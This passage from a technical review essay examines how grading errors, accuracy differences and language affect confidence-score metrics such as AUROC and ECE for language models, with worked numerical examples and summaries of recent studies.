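Mistral went from the most informative confidence to the third most informative. The correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on the other set, Natural Questions, and Cacioli no longer claims a relationship. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six anyway. (One sentence in the third version still says that Mistral benefits most from abstaining, which the corrected figures contradict.)

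The new grader also makes mistakes. In a further check across seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4. If the average share applied to Mistral, its true accuracy would be about 64%.

### Random and systematic grading errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish grading errors that are unrelated to the confidence score from those that depend on it. They describe AUROC as unbiased in the first case, but also note that it can move towards 0.5. It does so by a definite amount. Let p be the share of truly correct answers among those the grader accepts, and q the share among those it rejects. Then

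measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p − q) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

For a single set of answers, p and q are the same for every score, so this kind of error brings the scores' measured AUROCs closer together but doesn't change their order. The factor can differ between models. Suppose two models both have 60% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.80, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If it misses 26% of one model's correct answers and 53% of the other's, their measured AUROCs will be 0.72 and 0.67. At 90% accuracy, they would be 0.59 and 0.55, because most of the answers marked wrong would then be correct. Grading errors can therefore make measured AUROC depend on accuracy even when the true AUROC doesn't.

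In Cacioli's study, Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after correct answers that the grader had wrongly rejected were relabeled. If these rejections had been unrelated to the score, relabeling the answers would have raised the AUROC, so they must have had lower scores than Mistral's other correct answers. Counting these low-scoring answers as errors had inflated the original AUROC.

Santilli and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four sets of questions. Several common graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer and penalise long answers. The probability of a whole answer also falls with its length, since every additional word multiplies it by a number below one. Both the grade and the confidence score therefore tend to be low for long answers, whether or not the answers are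 right. With these graders, even answer length did fairly well as a confidence score, but it came last when another language model did the grading.

Language models also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them as graders, ideally after a check against human labels. They warn against using the same model for both grading and confidence, because it may make the same mistake in both.

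Exact grading avoids the problem with length for some tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) grades numerical answers and multiple-choice letters, so a response's length normally doesn't affect its grade. The paper notes an exception for responses the grader can't match to any option. These count as wrong, and if they tend to be long, length again affects both the score and the label.

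A common robustness check is to flip some labels at random, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) does with 10% to 30% of them. This simulates only grading errors that are unrelated to the score, so it would not have revealed the problem with Mistral.

Regrading the same answers with a different method is more informative. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the share of 790 answers marked correct rose from 25.9% with a word-overlap grader to 54.6% with a language model as the grader. The AUROC of one confidence score rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, and the two intervals overlap widely. Kim and Kang found that a stricter grading rule lowered accuracy by about 11 points but changed the AUROC gap between their two scores by only about 0.03. The stricter rule affected calibration more. After the bare question, it changed the gap in ECE by 0.18 on average,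 because the stated confidences were above the models' accuracy and the probability scores were mostly below it.

Researchers can also estimate a grader's error rates from a small sample of human labels and use them to correct the measured accuracies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one correction for several models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, but the grader misses 26% of the first model's correct answers and 53% of the second's. Their measured accuracies are 44% and 28%. Correcting both with the average miss rate gives about 73% and 47%, which widens the false difference from 16 points to 27.

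*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that a grader's error rates varied substantially with the pair of models it was comparing, so each model needs its own sample of human labels. Even with those labels, correcting the accuracies doesn't correct AUROC, which also depends on the confidence scores of the wrongly graded answers.

### Comparing language models at equal accuracy

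Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, address the effect of accuracy on ECE and the Brier score. They compared large models with small ones, and models that reason at length before answering with the same models answering directly. Larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). They propose three controls:

- **Shared outcomes:** keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong.
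- **Reweighting:** count the more accurate model's wrong answers more heavily and its right answers less, until its accuracy matches the other model's.
- **Shared candidates:** have both models rate the same set of answers, including each other's.

At least one control reversed the ranking by ECE in 72% of 120 comparisons. The first two controls either both reversed it or both left it unchanged in 79% of cases. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, with shared outcomes as a check.

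The reversals show that the rankings are fragile, but the new rankings could still be wrong. Equalising accuracy can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. For example, suppose that each classifier in the two-level example gives the correct probability for its own high and low scores. Suppose also that the 60% classifier is right only where the 90% classifier is right, and that neither classifier's scores depend on whether the other is right.

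| Comparison | ECE, 90% classifier | ECE, 60% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 0 | 0 |
| 90% classifier reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% classifier reweighted to 90% accuracy | 0 | 0.19 |
| Shared outcomes only | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated, but one clearly wins under each control, and which one wins depends on the control. A calibrated classifier that is usually right should give high confidence even to many of the answers that turn out wrong. Reweighting makes those wrong answers four times as common but leaves their confidence scores unchanged. If both classifiers instead give 100% confidence on every question, the control correctly shows no difference between them. Real models fall somewhere between perfect calibration and constant confidence.

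Reweighting also can't address the problem of easy errors, because it leaves AUROC unchanged.

Having two language models score the same candidate answers is the closest equivalent to testing image classifiers on one set of stored predictions, because both models are evaluated against the same correctness labels. But the models are then judging answers they didn't produce, which is a different task from judging their own. When Kim and Kang inserted answers into their prompts, models gave the reference answer an average confidence only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of the pairs, the confidence was the same. Stated confidence also depended on which of two correct names for the same thing was used.

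### Differences between languages

Accuracy also differs between languages, and two studies have tried to separate its effect from that of language itself. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) fits one regression of each metric on language, model and method, and another that adds accuracy. When the models stated their confidence as a number, adding accuracy explained a further 17% of the variation in ECE. But the regression assumes that the metric changes by the same amount for every point of accuracy, which isn't generally true of ECE.

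*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares English with African languages on translated test questions. On AfriMMLU, a test of general knowledge, seven models had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where their accuracy was half as high. Most of the AUROC gap remained among questions that were equally difficult in English. But the models answered almost every group of these questions less accurately in the African languages, so matching questions by their difficulty in English didn't equalise accuracy.

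The difference in AUROC closely followed the difference in accuracy across models and levels of difficulty (a correlation of 0.86), and the fitted AUROC difference was near zero when accuracies were equal. On a second test, AfriXNLI, selecting or reweighting the English questions to match accuracy reversed the AUROC gap.

Signal detection theory predicts a pattern like this if the models have weaker evidence in the African languages but judge it equally well. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would have a similar effect. The low AUROC may therefore come from a lack of knowledge rather than a separate defect in how the models judge their own answers. If so, better training data in these languages might improve both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores. Until then, people who ask questions in these languages get more wrong answers, and the confidence scores are less useful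 for identifying those errors.
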